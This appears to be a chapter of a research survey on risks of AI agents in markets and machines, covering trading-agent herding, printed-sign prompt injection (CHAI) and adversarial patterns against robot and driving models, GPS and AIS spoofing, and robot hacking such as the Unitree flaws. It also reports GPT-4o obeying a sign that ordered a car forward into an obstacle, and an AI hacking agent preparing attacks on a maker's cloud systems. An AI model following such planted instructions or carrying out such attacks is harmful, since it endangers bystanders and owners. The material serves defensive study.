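
In the simulation, requiring confirmation from a second source stopped the false headline completely because no second source carried it. It had no effect when the agents were reacting to prices. It also failed when the second source sometimes copied the first. When half of the 400 agents received such a false confirmation, the market crashed in 88% of runs.

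The freeze worked in both cases. Ordinary software blocked new orders as soon as the price fell unusually fast, without waiting for a model. It also stopped some legitimate trading. In an hour without any shock, it froze the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Gemini agents 2.4 times. A less sensitive setting reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

Stop-loss orders, a common safety measure, made price falls much worse. These orders sell automatically once the price has fallen by a set amount. When every agent had one set at 3%, the first sales triggered others, and 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half. An agent that reaches its loss limit should therefore stop trading and keep its shares, at least when many others have the same limit.

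### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If agents made unrelated mistakes, one agent's bad purchase would often meet another's bad sale. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how far this happens. They gave seven models 64 market situations and set aside the part of each trade explained by the gap between the price and the stock's true value. The rest of the trade is $r$. For the average over $N$ models, it has the variance

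$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{r}) = \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\sigma^2.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance for a single model and $\rho$ is the average correlation between models. Adding more models shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. The single-model variance was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so about half of the variance would remain no matter how many models were added.

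More capable models had more similar values of $r$, and whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. Firms that buy from different suppliers may therefore still have agents that react alike. But the study compared only seven models, so the pattern may not hold for others.

Agents that behave alike can also help a market. When Ross and colleagues gave simulated agents accurate information, the price stayed closer to the true value when agents made up a larger share of the market. They then gave every agent eight comments claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high and telling it to trade on the lower value. In a market made up entirely of agents, the pricing error grew to five to seven times the baseline. Part of this effect may come from the agents following instructions.

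The Bank of England has become more worried about AI in markets. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, said that the Bank saw no systemic risk from it at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026, the Bank was planning tests of herding, in which many AI agents make the same trade (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). Breeden warned that agents that respond alike could make prices swing more in a crisis (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). In November, Hall added that AI agents might collude or make it harder to find someone to trade with (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

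These are warnings about what could happen, and the experimental evidence is divided. In their survey, Ren and colleagues cite Federal Reserve experiments in which agents built on language models herded less than people did. They found no study that had measured herding among agents in live trading.

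## How can a vehicle, drone or robot be misled without being broken into?

A self-driving machine can work as designed and still do the wrong thing if its sensors deliver false information. An attacker can put up a misleading sign, leave a printed pattern in front of a camera or transmit a false satellite signal without a password or access to the machine's software. The false information can also reach traders and insurers, who use data on where ships and cars are.

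### From sensing to movement

A delivery robot on a pavement repeats the same cycle many times a second. Its sensors collect camera images, laser distance measurements, satellite signals and wheel rotations. Software uses these to estimate where the robot is and what is around it, for example a pedestrian four metres ahead. A planner then chooses an action, such as stopping, and a controller turns it into commands for the motors and brakes.

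The repetition gives some protection, because a mistake in one image may disappear in the next. It helps much less against a sign or pattern that stays in view.

Some newer machines use a vision-language model as the planner. It turns images into a short written command, such as "stop", which ordinary software carries out. Others use a vision-language-action model, which takes images and a written task and directly produces the robot's movements. Other software can easily check a written command before the machine moves, but there may be no such step when the model produces movements directly.

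### Signs that give orders to machines

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, designed printed signs that change the commands an AI model writes for a vehicle, drone or robot. They assume an attacker who can't touch the vehicle, hack its camera or see inside the model, but can send the model pictures and read its answers. This is a black-box attack, though they generously assume that the attacker also knows the machine's task and the operator's standing instructions to the model.

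The method chooses a sign's wording and appearance together. A second language model suggests short phrases, and a program pastes each one into sample images and shows them to the target model. The results go back to the second model, which uses them to suggest better phrases. Once the program has a short list, it tries many combinations of phrase and colour, keeps the most successful and searches for more like them. It is looking for the sign $\pi$ that works on as many of $n$ images as possible:

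$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[f(p,\, g(I_i,\pi)) = y_i\right]$$

Here $g$ pastes the sign into image $I_i$, $p$ is the operator's instructions, $f$ is the model and $y_i$ is the answer the attacker wants. As with printed patches, using many images helps the sign work from views the attacker can't predict. In the drone-landing test, signs designed for a single view worked 84.4% of the time on that view but 48.4% on new images. A sign designed for many views worked about equally well on the images used to design it and on new ones.

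The team tested the attack on three tasks. In the landing test, a drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, and the attacker put a sign on the crowded one. In the driving test, a research system called DriveLM chose an action from photographs of real streets. In the tracking test, a drone system called CloudTrack searched for a police car, and the attacker put a false label on an ordinary car. The two drone tests used simulated scenes. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

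| Task | GPT-4o, images used to design the sign | GPT-4o, new images | InternVL, images used to design the sign | InternVL, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 72.8% | 71.4% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 81.8% | 81.9% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Drone tracking | 92.0% | 91.0% | 92.5% | 66.5% |

The paper's introduction gives a higher figure for tracking, 95.5%, which many summaries repeat. UC Santa Cruz's own account, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, also gives 68.1% for drone landing instead of 72.8%. Neither difference changes the overall result.

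The results for InternVL, a small open model, overstate the effect of the attack, because the model mistakenly gave the attacker's answer on 15% to 33% of the new images even without a sign. In the driving test, the sign added only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o almost never made these mistakes without a sign, so nearly all of its errors came from the attack.

A sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. In the landing test on GPT-4o, a poorly chosen phrase in the best colours worked 6.3% of the time, a good phrase in plain colours 25.5%, and a good phrase in the best colours 72.8%. The signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which would make it harder for some passers-by to recognise them as attacks.

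Printed patches without words succeeded much less often. On another open model, LLaVA, a patch covering 5.5% of the landing image worked 10% of the time, and one covering 64%, which anyone would notice, worked only 40% of the time.

Burbano and colleagues also tested the signs beyond single images. In a flight simulator, a drone always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign, but it landed on the dangerous roof in 92% of runs when a sign there said that roof was safe. They then printed signs for a test with a small robotic car and parked a second car in its path, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o ordered the car forward 87.8% of the time when the sign was on the parked car and 92.5% when the sign was beside it, compared with 4.3% without a sign. With InternVL, the rates were 54.3% and 42.1%, compared with 17.4% without a sign.

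In its explanations, GPT-4o recognised that the car might hit something but took the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. The sign in this test gave an order, so it was a prompt injection. The false label on the ordinary car gave no order and was closer to information injection. A machine that ignored every instruction in its surroundings could therefore still be misled by the label and follow the wrong car.

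### Patterns that disrupt robots and driving models

A pattern with no words in it can also disrupt a robot. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a patterned ball with a radius of 3 cm in the workspace of a two-armed robot. Two vision-language-action models, RDT and Pi0, controlled the robot in tasks such as picking up bottles.

The team designed the pattern in a simulator without looking inside the models. As in the query-based attacks on image models, the program changed many values at once, in this case all 49,152 colour values of the pattern. It ran the robot with a random set of small changes $\Delta$ added to the pattern $P$, then ran it again with the same changes subtracted:

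$$\text{estimated gradient} = \frac{L(P + c\Delta) - L(P - c\Delta)}{2c}\,\Delta$$

Each entry of $\Delta$ is +1 or −1, and $c$ sets the size of the changes. The loss $L$ is lower when the robot fails its task, strays from its usual path or moves jerkily. Two runs give only a rough estimate, but the errors partly cancel over hundreds of steps.

On the real robot, the ball reduced the average success rate on five tasks from 43.2% to 17.6% with the RDT model and from 60.2% to 28.4% with the Pi0 model. In simulated scenes with changing light and irrelevant objects, both models succeeded roughly a third of the time without the ball and about 2% of the time with it in view.

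Yang and colleagues give no results for a plain ball, so some of this fall may come from having any unfamiliar object on the table. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) includes such a comparison for the robot model OpenVLA in a simulator. The robot failed 23.5% of its tasks normally, 39.5% with a harmless picture in view and 79.3% to 86.0% with pictures designed to disrupt it. The harmless picture accounts for roughly a quarter of the increase. Designing one of the disruptive pictures took about 200,000 queries, which is realistic for someone with a copy of the model but not for someone who can only watch a robot at work.

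Han and colleagues' pictures look like ordinary images rather than noise. A real robot arm froze when the team showed it a printed one, and resumed its task when they removed the picture. They give no success rate for the real arm. In a warehouse or factory, such an attack would likely waste time and damage goods, so it would be more useful for sabotage than for theft.

Research on driving models shows a similar weakness. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested three research models by placing patterns on simulated bus shelters and billboards. Patterns designed for one model kept 73% to 91% of their effect on the others, so a fleet owner gains little protection by using a different model from everyone else. The transferred patterns also misled the models in 65% to 79% of video frames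 during the critical seconds, so software that ignores brief errors would not have filtered them out.

Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, painted a simulated car with a pattern calculated to mislead driving models. The driving model Dolphins then made wrong plans in 78% of cases, while a random pattern caused none. Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, altered the video file itself, which an attacker on the roadside can't do. Their attack changed Dolphins' descriptions of driving scenes 46% of the time, compared with 71% and 84% for two general-purpose models.

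These studies used simulated cars or small laboratory vehicles, not commercial fleets, and Fernandez and colleagues gave theirs a single camera. Many commercial driverless cars also have radar and laser sensors, and separate software that brakes for obstacles. The studies show that the models are easy to mislead, but they can't show how often a complete commercial vehicle would crash.

### False laser and satellite signals

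Sensor spoofing changes what a sensor receives instead of what is in front of it. Laser ranging, or lidar, sends out a pulse of light and measures the time $t$ until the echo returns. The distance is

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. An echo from a wall 30 metres away takes about 200 nanoseconds. If an attacker fires a matching pulse into the sensor 67 nanoseconds after it sends its own, the lidar registers an object at 10 metres that isn't there. A car might then brake sharply on an empty road. The attacker has to hit a small moving sensor with precisely timed light, and some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses to make this harder. Burbano and colleagues cite one study of such attacks on fast-moving self-driving vehicles. The recent incidents at sea involve satellite navigation or broadcast positions instead.

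A satellite receiver also measures time. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and the receiver works out its distance from the delay. For satellite $i$, the measured distance is

$$\rho_i = \lVert x - s_i \rVert + c\,b,$$

where $x$ is the receiver's position, $s_i$ is the satellite's position and $b$ is the error of the receiver's clock. The position has three coordinates and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. An attacker who imitates the signals with slightly different delays can make it calculate another position. Shifting one signal by a millionth of a second changes that distance by 300 metres.

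GPS signals are very weak after travelling about 20,000 km, and the civilian signal format is public, so a nearby transmitter can drown out the real signals or replace them. Drowning them out, called jamming, usually leaves the receiver without a position, which at least alerts the operator. Spoofing, which replaces them with false signals, is more dangerous for an autonomous machine because the receiver reports a normal-looking position that is wrong.

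### Ships in the wrong place

The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground off Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, in May 2025, according to *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) from the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS. The study described there, *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026), attributes the grounding to GPS spoofing in the Red Sea and found that the spoofing had been going on for months before the accident.

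The researchers used positions broadcast by more than 367,000 ships between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They looked for areas where many ships seemed to move in physically impossible ways at the same time, which suggests outside interference affected them all. They found 31 such areas, with strong evidence of spoofing in at least 22. Many were near conflicts or connected with economic sanctions.

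*GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes an incident on 29 January 2026 involving seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach. "Interference" can mean jamming as well as spoofing, so this case is weaker evidence of false positions.

Ships broadcast their positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio system meant to prevent collisions. If someone spoofs a ship's satellite receiver, the crew may broadcast a false position without knowing it. A crew can also falsify its own position, and someone else can broadcast signals for a ship that doesn't exist, because ordinary AIS messages carry no proof of who sent them.

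The Russian oil tanker Pirop broadcast positions about 800 km apart on 27 August 2026, according to FleetLeaks' *Russian 'Dark Fleet' Exploits AIS to Evade Sanctions* (2026), which cites a Financial Times report. A tanker at a typical speed of 28 km/h covers about 670 km in a day, so at least one of the positions was almost certainly false.

Around 21 November 2026, a false signal on tracking websites showed an Iranian supertanker called Khat Shekan sailing past an American naval blockade near the Strait of Hormuz. Within hours, the tracking service TankerTrackers declared that no such ship existed, and satellite images showed nothing on the reported route, according to FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026). Euronews' *Tracker says Iranian tanker reported in Strait of Hormuz is fake* (2026) also reported the finding. The signal still attracted attention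 the next day. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) said that the episode raised new questions about how well analysts can track ships there.

### How false positions reach traders and insurers

Commodity traders use ship positions to estimate how much oil is on its way to market before official figures come out. A supertanker carries about two million barrels. If a program that counts tankers leaving the Gulf accepted the Khat Shekan signal, it would add that amount to its estimate and could predict that the blockade was failing and oil prices would fall. This is a form of information injection that uses a radio message instead of a news story.

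*Covert Mideast Oil Flows Are Keeping Global Prices in Check* (Longley, Di Paola and colleagues, 2026) linked covert exports from the Gulf to world oil prices. Those exports were real oil, so the link doesn't show that a phantom tanker can move prices. There is no well-documented case of a trading program losing money because of a false ship position. Such a loss would be hard to identify, since oil prices move for many other reasons.

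Ship insurers can use the same data to check whether a vessel entered a war zone, which may require a higher premium, or visited a port under sanctions. A shipowner could hide either by broadcasting a false position. Public evidence is also missing on how often false positions have led insurers to charge too little or pay a claim they should have refused. The MSC Antonia case differs because spoofing contributed to physical damage, not to a mistake by an insurer's model.

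Car insurers face a smaller version of the problem when they set premiums from driving data. A phone app or a device in the car records distance, speed, braking and the time of day, and a model turns these into a risk score. The customer has the easiest access to this data and a reason to change it. A driver could feed the app false locations or leave the phone at home. If an insurer charged 5 pence per mile (an invented price), hiding 4,000 miles a year would save the driver £200. An insurer can compare the app's total with the car's odometer at renewal, which would expose missing miles but not falsified braking data. There are no reliable public figures on how often drivers do this or what it costs insurers.

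### Checking one sensor against another

A machine can compare what its sensors report. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second should be about 1.5 metres further along after one second. If the predicted position is $\hat{z}_t$ and the satellite receiver reports $z_t$, the robot accepts the reading only if

$$\lVert z_t - \hat{z}_t \rVert \le \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest difference it tolerates. With a limit of 5 metres, it would reject a sudden jump of 50 metres.

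An attacker can get around position checks by moving the false position slowly. If the robot uses each accepted reading as its next starting point, a false drift of 0.2 metres per second passes every check but puts the robot 120 metres off course after ten minutes. Counting wheel turns over the whole ten minutes would probably reveal the error. But wheels slip and motion sensors become less accurate over time, so a check over a longer period has to allow a larger discrepancy.

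Maps offer another check. If a robot's satellite position is in the middle of a river, its receiver is suspect. A camera can also look for buildings that the map shows nearby. But maps go out of date, and they don't show whether a person is standing in front of the robot. Another independent source of position would also help. The Maritime Executive's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* proposes using communication satellites and mobile-phone towers where GPS is jammed, and the same signals could reveal a spoofed position.

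Physics checks are weakest against false data that is physically possible. The method that found 31 suspicious areas at sea looks for many ships moving strangely at once, so it isn't designed to catch a single invented tanker that moves at a normal speed. Satellite images exposed the Khat Shekan because they didn't depend on its radio signal.

How a car combines its sensors' readings matters as much as how many sensors it has. If it brakes whenever any sensor detects an obstacle, a pattern that misleads the camera can't hide a pedestrian from the lidar, but one false laser echo can stop the car. If two sensors must agree before it brakes, a false echo alone can't stop it, but an attacker who misleads one of them may be able to hide a pedestrian.

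### Should a machine obey a sign?

The simplest defence against CHAI is to ignore written instructions in camera images. Burbano and colleagues consider this workable only in restricted settings. A warehouse robot could accept orders only from its control system, but a car on a public road has to understand temporary signs and people directing traffic. Checking who wrote a sign is also difficult there, because the car can't know in advance everyone entitled to direct it. The team plans to study ways to authenticate text and to check whether an instruction fits the machine's task and safety rules, according to UC Santa Cruz, but it has not yet tested a defence.

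A machine could let a sign make it slow down or stop, but never let a sign cancel a warning from another sensor. In the test with the small car, a simple distance sensor connected to the brakes would have detected the car ahead regardless of the sign. This rule would prevent the collision, but anyone with a printed stop sign could still hold up a delivery robot. It also wouldn't have helped the drone that followed a falsely labelled car, since no safety limit was involved.

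When sensors disagree, the machine can stop and alert a person. That works well for a robot arm or a slow delivery robot. But a car on a motorway needs to reach the hard shoulder first, a large ship can take kilometres to stop, and a drone with a failing battery has to land somewhere. The company running the machine therefore has to plan a safe response for each situation that doesn't rely on the suspect sensor. An attacker may also want to cause delays by making machines stop. If a false signal makes 50 delivery robots wait 20 minutes each for a person to help, the company loses nearly 17 hours of work, even though every robot responded safely.

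## How do intruders take control of robots and vehicles?

An intruder who breaks into a robot can change the software that reads its sensors, so they don't have to mislead the sensors. They can also switch off the safety checks that would catch a false reading. Robots and modern cars contain ordinary computers with wireless connections, so these break-ins have a lot in common with attacks on phones and office servers.

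### Ways in

Short-range radio is a common weak point because owners use it to set up new machines. A robot doesn't have the Wi-Fi password at first, so the owner sends the password from a phone over Bluetooth. To receive it, the robot has to accept a message from a device it has never connected to. If the robot doesn't check who is sending the message, anyone nearby can send one too.

Many robots and cars stay connected to the maker's servers so that owners can control them from an app, and a mistake in how those servers check permissions can expose every connected machine. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that a researcher known as tokay0 found such a mistake in Shark's robot vacuums. Each vacuum had its own digital certificate to identify it to the servers, but the certificate also allowed it to send commands to other vacuums. The researcher bought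 two vacuums and used the certificate from one to control the other. On some models, this also gave access to the live camera, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. About 674,000 vacuums in one region sent replies linked to the command feature within 24 hours, though nobody has shown that criminals hacked any of them. SharkNinja fixed the fault on its servers in July 2026.

Software updates are a third route, since a robot will install any update that appears to come from its maker. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cyber security agency, describes a weakness in updates for robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. An outsider could alter an update and the robot would still accept it as genuine. The weakness appeared to affect all of Unitree's products in late February 2026, but there was no publicly known way to install an altered update without the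 owner noticing.

Some robots also have a remote operator, who steers or supervises them from a tablet or control room. The Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics, is popular with armed forces and security teams. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that anyone connected to its internal Wi-Fi could open its control page without a login, watch through its cameras and steer it. A related flaw let an attacker cut off the real operator and stop them regaining control. INCIBE's advisory listed no fix.

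Very few known flaws require an attacker to touch the machine. In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, published a database of weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software. Attackers could exploit 79.1% of the 1,134 assessed flaws over a network or from nearby, and only eight required physical contact. The database counts reported weaknesses, so it doesn't show how often anyone attacks a robot.

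### What an intruder gains

The most obvious danger is that an intruder could control a robot's movement. Olivier Laflamme, a security researcher who broke into Unitree's G1 humanoid, warned that an intruder could disable its collision detection and replace the AI models it uses to recognise objects (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*). The robot weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg), heavy enough to injure somebody.

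An intruder can also use the robot's cameras and microphones to spy on the workplace. The maker may already receive some of this data. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) found that a Unitree G1 continuously sent audio, visual, spatial and motor data to outside servers without clear consent. Unitree disputed this, saying that its robots work offline by default and, once connected, send only basic data such as serial numbers and health status, according to the Chinese technology site Pandaily. A firm can check by monitoring which servers its own robot contacts and how much it sends, since basic data should take up much less space than video.

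Third, intruders gain a path into the company's network. Some office systems trust any device that is already on the network, including a robot connected to the office Wi-Fi. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* also describes an AI hacking agent that ran on a G1, mapped the maker's cloud systems and prepared an attack on them. An intruder could use the same kind of program against the robot owner's servers.

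### The Jeep recall of 2015

The best-known vehicle break-in was a demonstration. In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee on a highway near St. Louis while Andy Greenberg, a *Wired* reporter who had agreed to the test, was driving it. From a laptop miles away, the researchers turned on the wipers and cut the transmission, and the car slowed to a crawl in traffic. Later, in a car park, they disabled the brakes.

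The researchers got in through the entertainment system, which had a mobile-phone connection. That system was not meant to control the brakes, but it was linked to the car's internal network, which carries commands to the brakes, engine and steering. The parts on that network generally acted on any correctly formatted message without checking who had sent it.

Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles within days and posted owners a USB stick with new software. The mobile operator, Sprint, also blocked the route through its network, which protected cars immediately. The new software helped only owners who installed it.

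### Unitree's shared keys, 2025

Unitree's robots attract researchers partly because they are cheap and easy to buy. On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth setup of four models: the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. The robots encrypted their setup messages, but all four models used the same keys, which were built into the software. Makris had published the keys in July, as IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports. Anyone with the keys could pose as the owner of any of these robots, then use a second flaw, in the Wi-Fi setup, to take full control of the robot's computer.

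A hacked robot could also look for others within Bluetooth range and break into them, with no further help from the attacker. Malicious software that spreads like this is called a worm. If each hacked robot infected one more every ten minutes (an invented figure), one robot could become 64 within an hour, as long as enough robots were within range.

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May. The company stopped answering in July, so they published the flaw before a fix was available. On 29 September Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 7.3 out of 10 and lists G1 software up to version 1.4.4 as affected. GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), from another public database, records a working demonstration but no malicious use.

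Police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing a Go2 at the time. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that he had tried to warn the police before going public, but they ignored him.

### Two more routes into the G1, 2026

On 27 August 2026 Laflamme disclosed two more ways to take full control of the G1 EDU, the research version of the humanoid. Each used a chain of flaws, in which one gives access to the next. Both affected software up to version 1.5.2.

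One attack chain starts from the robot's network. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), the robot accepted commands from that network without a login, and its AI chatbot had a file-upload feature that did not check where files went. This flaw scores 8.8, compared with 7.3 for the 2025 flaw on the same scale.

The other chain starts from Bluetooth range and scores 7.5 in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026). This time the attacker needed the particular robot's key, but Unitree's cloud service would reveal it to anyone logged in to a free account, without checking that the account owned the robot. At a hacker conference in December 2025, researchers had already described using another serious flaw in Unitree's cloud to take over any G1 connected to the internet, according to the programme published by the Chaos Computer Club (CCC).

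Laflamme said the Bluetooth attack could also spread from robot to robot. He tested this on two robots in one room, so it's unclear how far it would spread in a warehouse with dozens.

Unitree responded much better than in 2025. It added the missing ownership check in July, before Laflamme published, and had paid him $5,000 by early August. Paganini reports that Laflamme called the cooperation close to ideal. The flaws inside the robot took longer to fix. On 28 August, The Hacker News reported in *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) that it could not find a confirmed fixed version for owners to install. Laflamme later said that version 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, reportedly blocks the attack, but according to Modern Robotics & A.I., he had not checked it himself.

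### What have criminals done?

Criminals stopped or altered many business machines in 2025 and 2026, mostly by attacking the servers and controllers around them. Supermarket refrigeration is the clearest case of intruders changing how equipment works. *French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers* (Bosch, 2026) reports that an attack in autumn 2026 disrupted cooling at about 700 French supermarkets. *FBI issues warning as hackers target grocery store refrigerators* (Marsden, 2026) reports that on 5 November the FBI and other agencies warned that attackers were changing the settings of internet-connected temperature controllers. At least one incident had affected three blood service facilities outside the United States. These controllers aren't robots, but the intruders did reach physical machines through the internet, and the victims risked spoiled stock.

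Attackers can stop automated warehouse equipment without taking control of it, because it relies on software to direct which boxes it moves. The Japanese office supplier Askul announced in *ランサムウェア感染によるシステム障害発生について* (2025) that ransomware, which locks systems until the victim pays, had stopped its orders and shipments on 19 October 2025. The attack also disrupted automated logistics systems, according to ThaiCERT's *Askul Confirms Data Breach Affecting Over 700,000 Records Following Ransomware Attack* (2025). Jiji Press' *Askul Resumes System-Based Shipments after Cyberattack* (2025) reports that Askul began shipping with its logistics system again on 17 December, at first from only two centres, with eight more to follow. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone steered a machine.

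Attacks on companies that supply devices for cars have had similar results. In March 2026, an attack on Intoxalock, whose court-ordered breath tests prevent drunk drivers from starting their cars, left thousands of Americans unable to drive, according to Semafor's *Breathalyzer cyberattack blocks US drivers* (2026). In January, attackers had disrupted the Russian alarm company Delta. Customers reported cars that wouldn't unlock and engines that shut down while the car was moving, but The Record could not verify those reports (*Russian security systems firm Delta hit by cyberattack, services disrupted*).

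In mid-2025, criminals broke into the system behind a companion app, took over the ignition and door locks of vehicles, and demanded a ransom from the owners, according to WardsAuto. The same article cites a security vendor's finding that 67% of the vehicle-related incidents in its 2026 report involved cloud systems or the data links in cars. Another vendor, VicOne, counted 477 incidents in the car industry in the second quarter of 2026 and found them concentrated in company IT. The two vendors probably count different things, but neither set of findings points to many attacks by radio from near the car.

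There seems to be no confirmed case from these two years of criminals taking over a robotaxi fleet or using the Unitree flaws against a business. Attacks on warehouse robots are also still only demonstrations. Laskov (2026) reports in *Hacking warehouses by all means necessary* that Sergey Sidorov and Haidar Kabibo showed attacks on barcode scanners, label printers, robots and sorting systems. They singled out the warehouse management system, the central software that tracks stock and assigns work, because an attack on it can halt the whole building.

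### False records from a hacked machine

A ransomware attack is obvious at once, but a quiet intruder can leave the robot working and change what it reports. Suppose a firm has a store of spare parts where employees take what they need, and a robot counts the shelves each night. Yesterday there were 200 filters. Employees took 20, so 180 remain, but the hacked robot reports 80. (All the figures here are invented.)

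The firm's software orders more filters when stock falls below 100 and fills the shelf to 300. It therefore orders 220 that nobody needs, which at £25 each ties up £5,500. The software also concludes that employees took 120 filters in a day. If it forecasts daily demand by giving the latest figure a weight of 0.2 and the old forecast a weight of 0.8, the forecast goes from 20 to

$$0.2 \times 120 + 0.8 \times 20 = 40.$$

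Even if the firm repairs the robot and corrects the stock level the next morning, the forecast stays too high. The error shrinks by a fifth each day and takes two weeks to fall below one filter. A thief would instead want the robot to overstate the stock. If an employee stole 60 filters and the robot kept reporting a full shelf, the firm would discover the theft only when somebody reached for a filter that wasn't there.

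These false counts are information injection when the ordering software uses them, and they also become data poisoning if the firm later trains a model on them. Before retraining that model, the firm has to work out when the intruder got in and delete the records from that time.

An intruder with full control of a robot can rewrite its sensor logs. If the robot injures someone, the firm and its insurer will need those logs to find out what it detected and whether it tried to stop. Having the robot sign its logs doesn't help, because the intruder can use the robot's own key to sign false ones. It helps more to send each entry straight away to a separate server, where the robot can add records but can't change old ones. False entries made after the break-in will still get through, so the firm also needs a way to check the logs that doesn't depend on the robot, such as delivery notes or an occasional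 count by hand.

### Which defences would have worked?

The table compares common defences with the Bluetooth attacks on Unitree's robots in 2025 and 2026.

| Defence | Shared-key flaw, 2025 | Bluetooth chain, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A separate key for each robot | One published key would not have opened every robot | No help, because the cloud service gave the key away |
| Signed updates | No help against the break-in itself | No help against the break-in itself |
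| A separate network for robots | Keeps the intruder away from office systems, but not out of the robot | The same |
| Bluetooth switched off after setup | Blocks the attack | Blocks the attack |
| An independent safe stop | Reduces the risk of injury | Reduces the risk of injury |
| A working disclosure programme | Could have brought a fix before publication | Brought the cloud fix before publication |

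Giving each device its own key limits how much an attacker gains from one leak, but the servers must also check what each key's holder is allowed to do. Shark gave every vacuum its own certificate but still allowed one vacuum to send commands to another.

A robot that requires signed updates rejects any update without the maker's valid signature. This would address the update weakness that INCIBE described in February 2026. Signing doesn't stop an intruder who already has full control from changing files directly, so a robot should also check its software each time it starts. The maker also has to keep its signing key secret. VicOne describes a 2021 car that accepted updates signed with test keys anyone could download, although an attacker needed access to the car's USB port.

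Owners can put their robots on a separate network without waiting for the maker. In IEEE Spectrum, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised Unitree owners to do this and to turn off Bluetooth. A separate network would also have kept most attackers from using the other 2026 chain, which starts from the robot's own network. But a hacked robot that shares a network with 50 others can still attack them, so the operator of a large warehouse may want several small networks.

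A safe stop has to work even when an intruder controls the main computer, so the emergency button should act on the motors or brakes through a separate circuit rather than send a request to that computer. Cutting the power is fine for a wheeled delivery robot, but a humanoid that loses power falls over, so it needs a separate controller that can lower it to the ground. Intruders can also target the stop itself. On the Vision 60, strangers on the robot's Wi-Fi could trigger it.

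Disclosure programmes give researchers someone to report a flaw to and sometimes a reward. Unitree paid Laflamme a few thousand dollars, less than the price of one G1 robot, which sells for about $20,000. Many robot makers still need to improve. In the Robotic Hacking Community's database, 49.8% of the 255 flaws specific to robots had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software.

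### Standards for vehicles and robots

Carmakers have had to take security more seriously since the Jeep recall. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes security part of type approval, the official permission to sell a model. According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, manufacturers need a certified company-wide system for managing cyber risks and must show that each vehicle type is protected against them. The rule has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new types in Great Britain since June 2026.

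Most manufacturers use ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard from 2021, to meet UN R155, the regulation on vehicle cybersecurity. Engineers list what an attacker might want to reach, such as the brakes, trace the possible routes, rate the risk of each and record how they reduced that risk. Done properly, this analysis would have revealed the path from the Jeep's entertainment system to its brakes. A companion rule, UN R156, covers software updates.

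According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, UN R155 applies to cars, goods vehicles, trailers with electronic controls and some automated quad bikes. In September 2026 a UN working group was still reviewing changes for vehicles that several companies build in stages, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Approval of a car doesn't guarantee the security of a device fitted afterwards, so a car that meets every requirement can still fail to start when the breath-test company's servers go down.

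Humanoid and warehouse robots aren't in any of those vehicle categories, but other rules apply to them, including the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital parts, and GB/T 45502-2025, a Chinese security baseline for service robots. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* names both among the requirements that robot makers may have to meet. A company buying robots can also set its own conditions in the contract, such as a separate key for each machine and a deadline for security fixes.

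## How are software agents that can trade or pay taken over?

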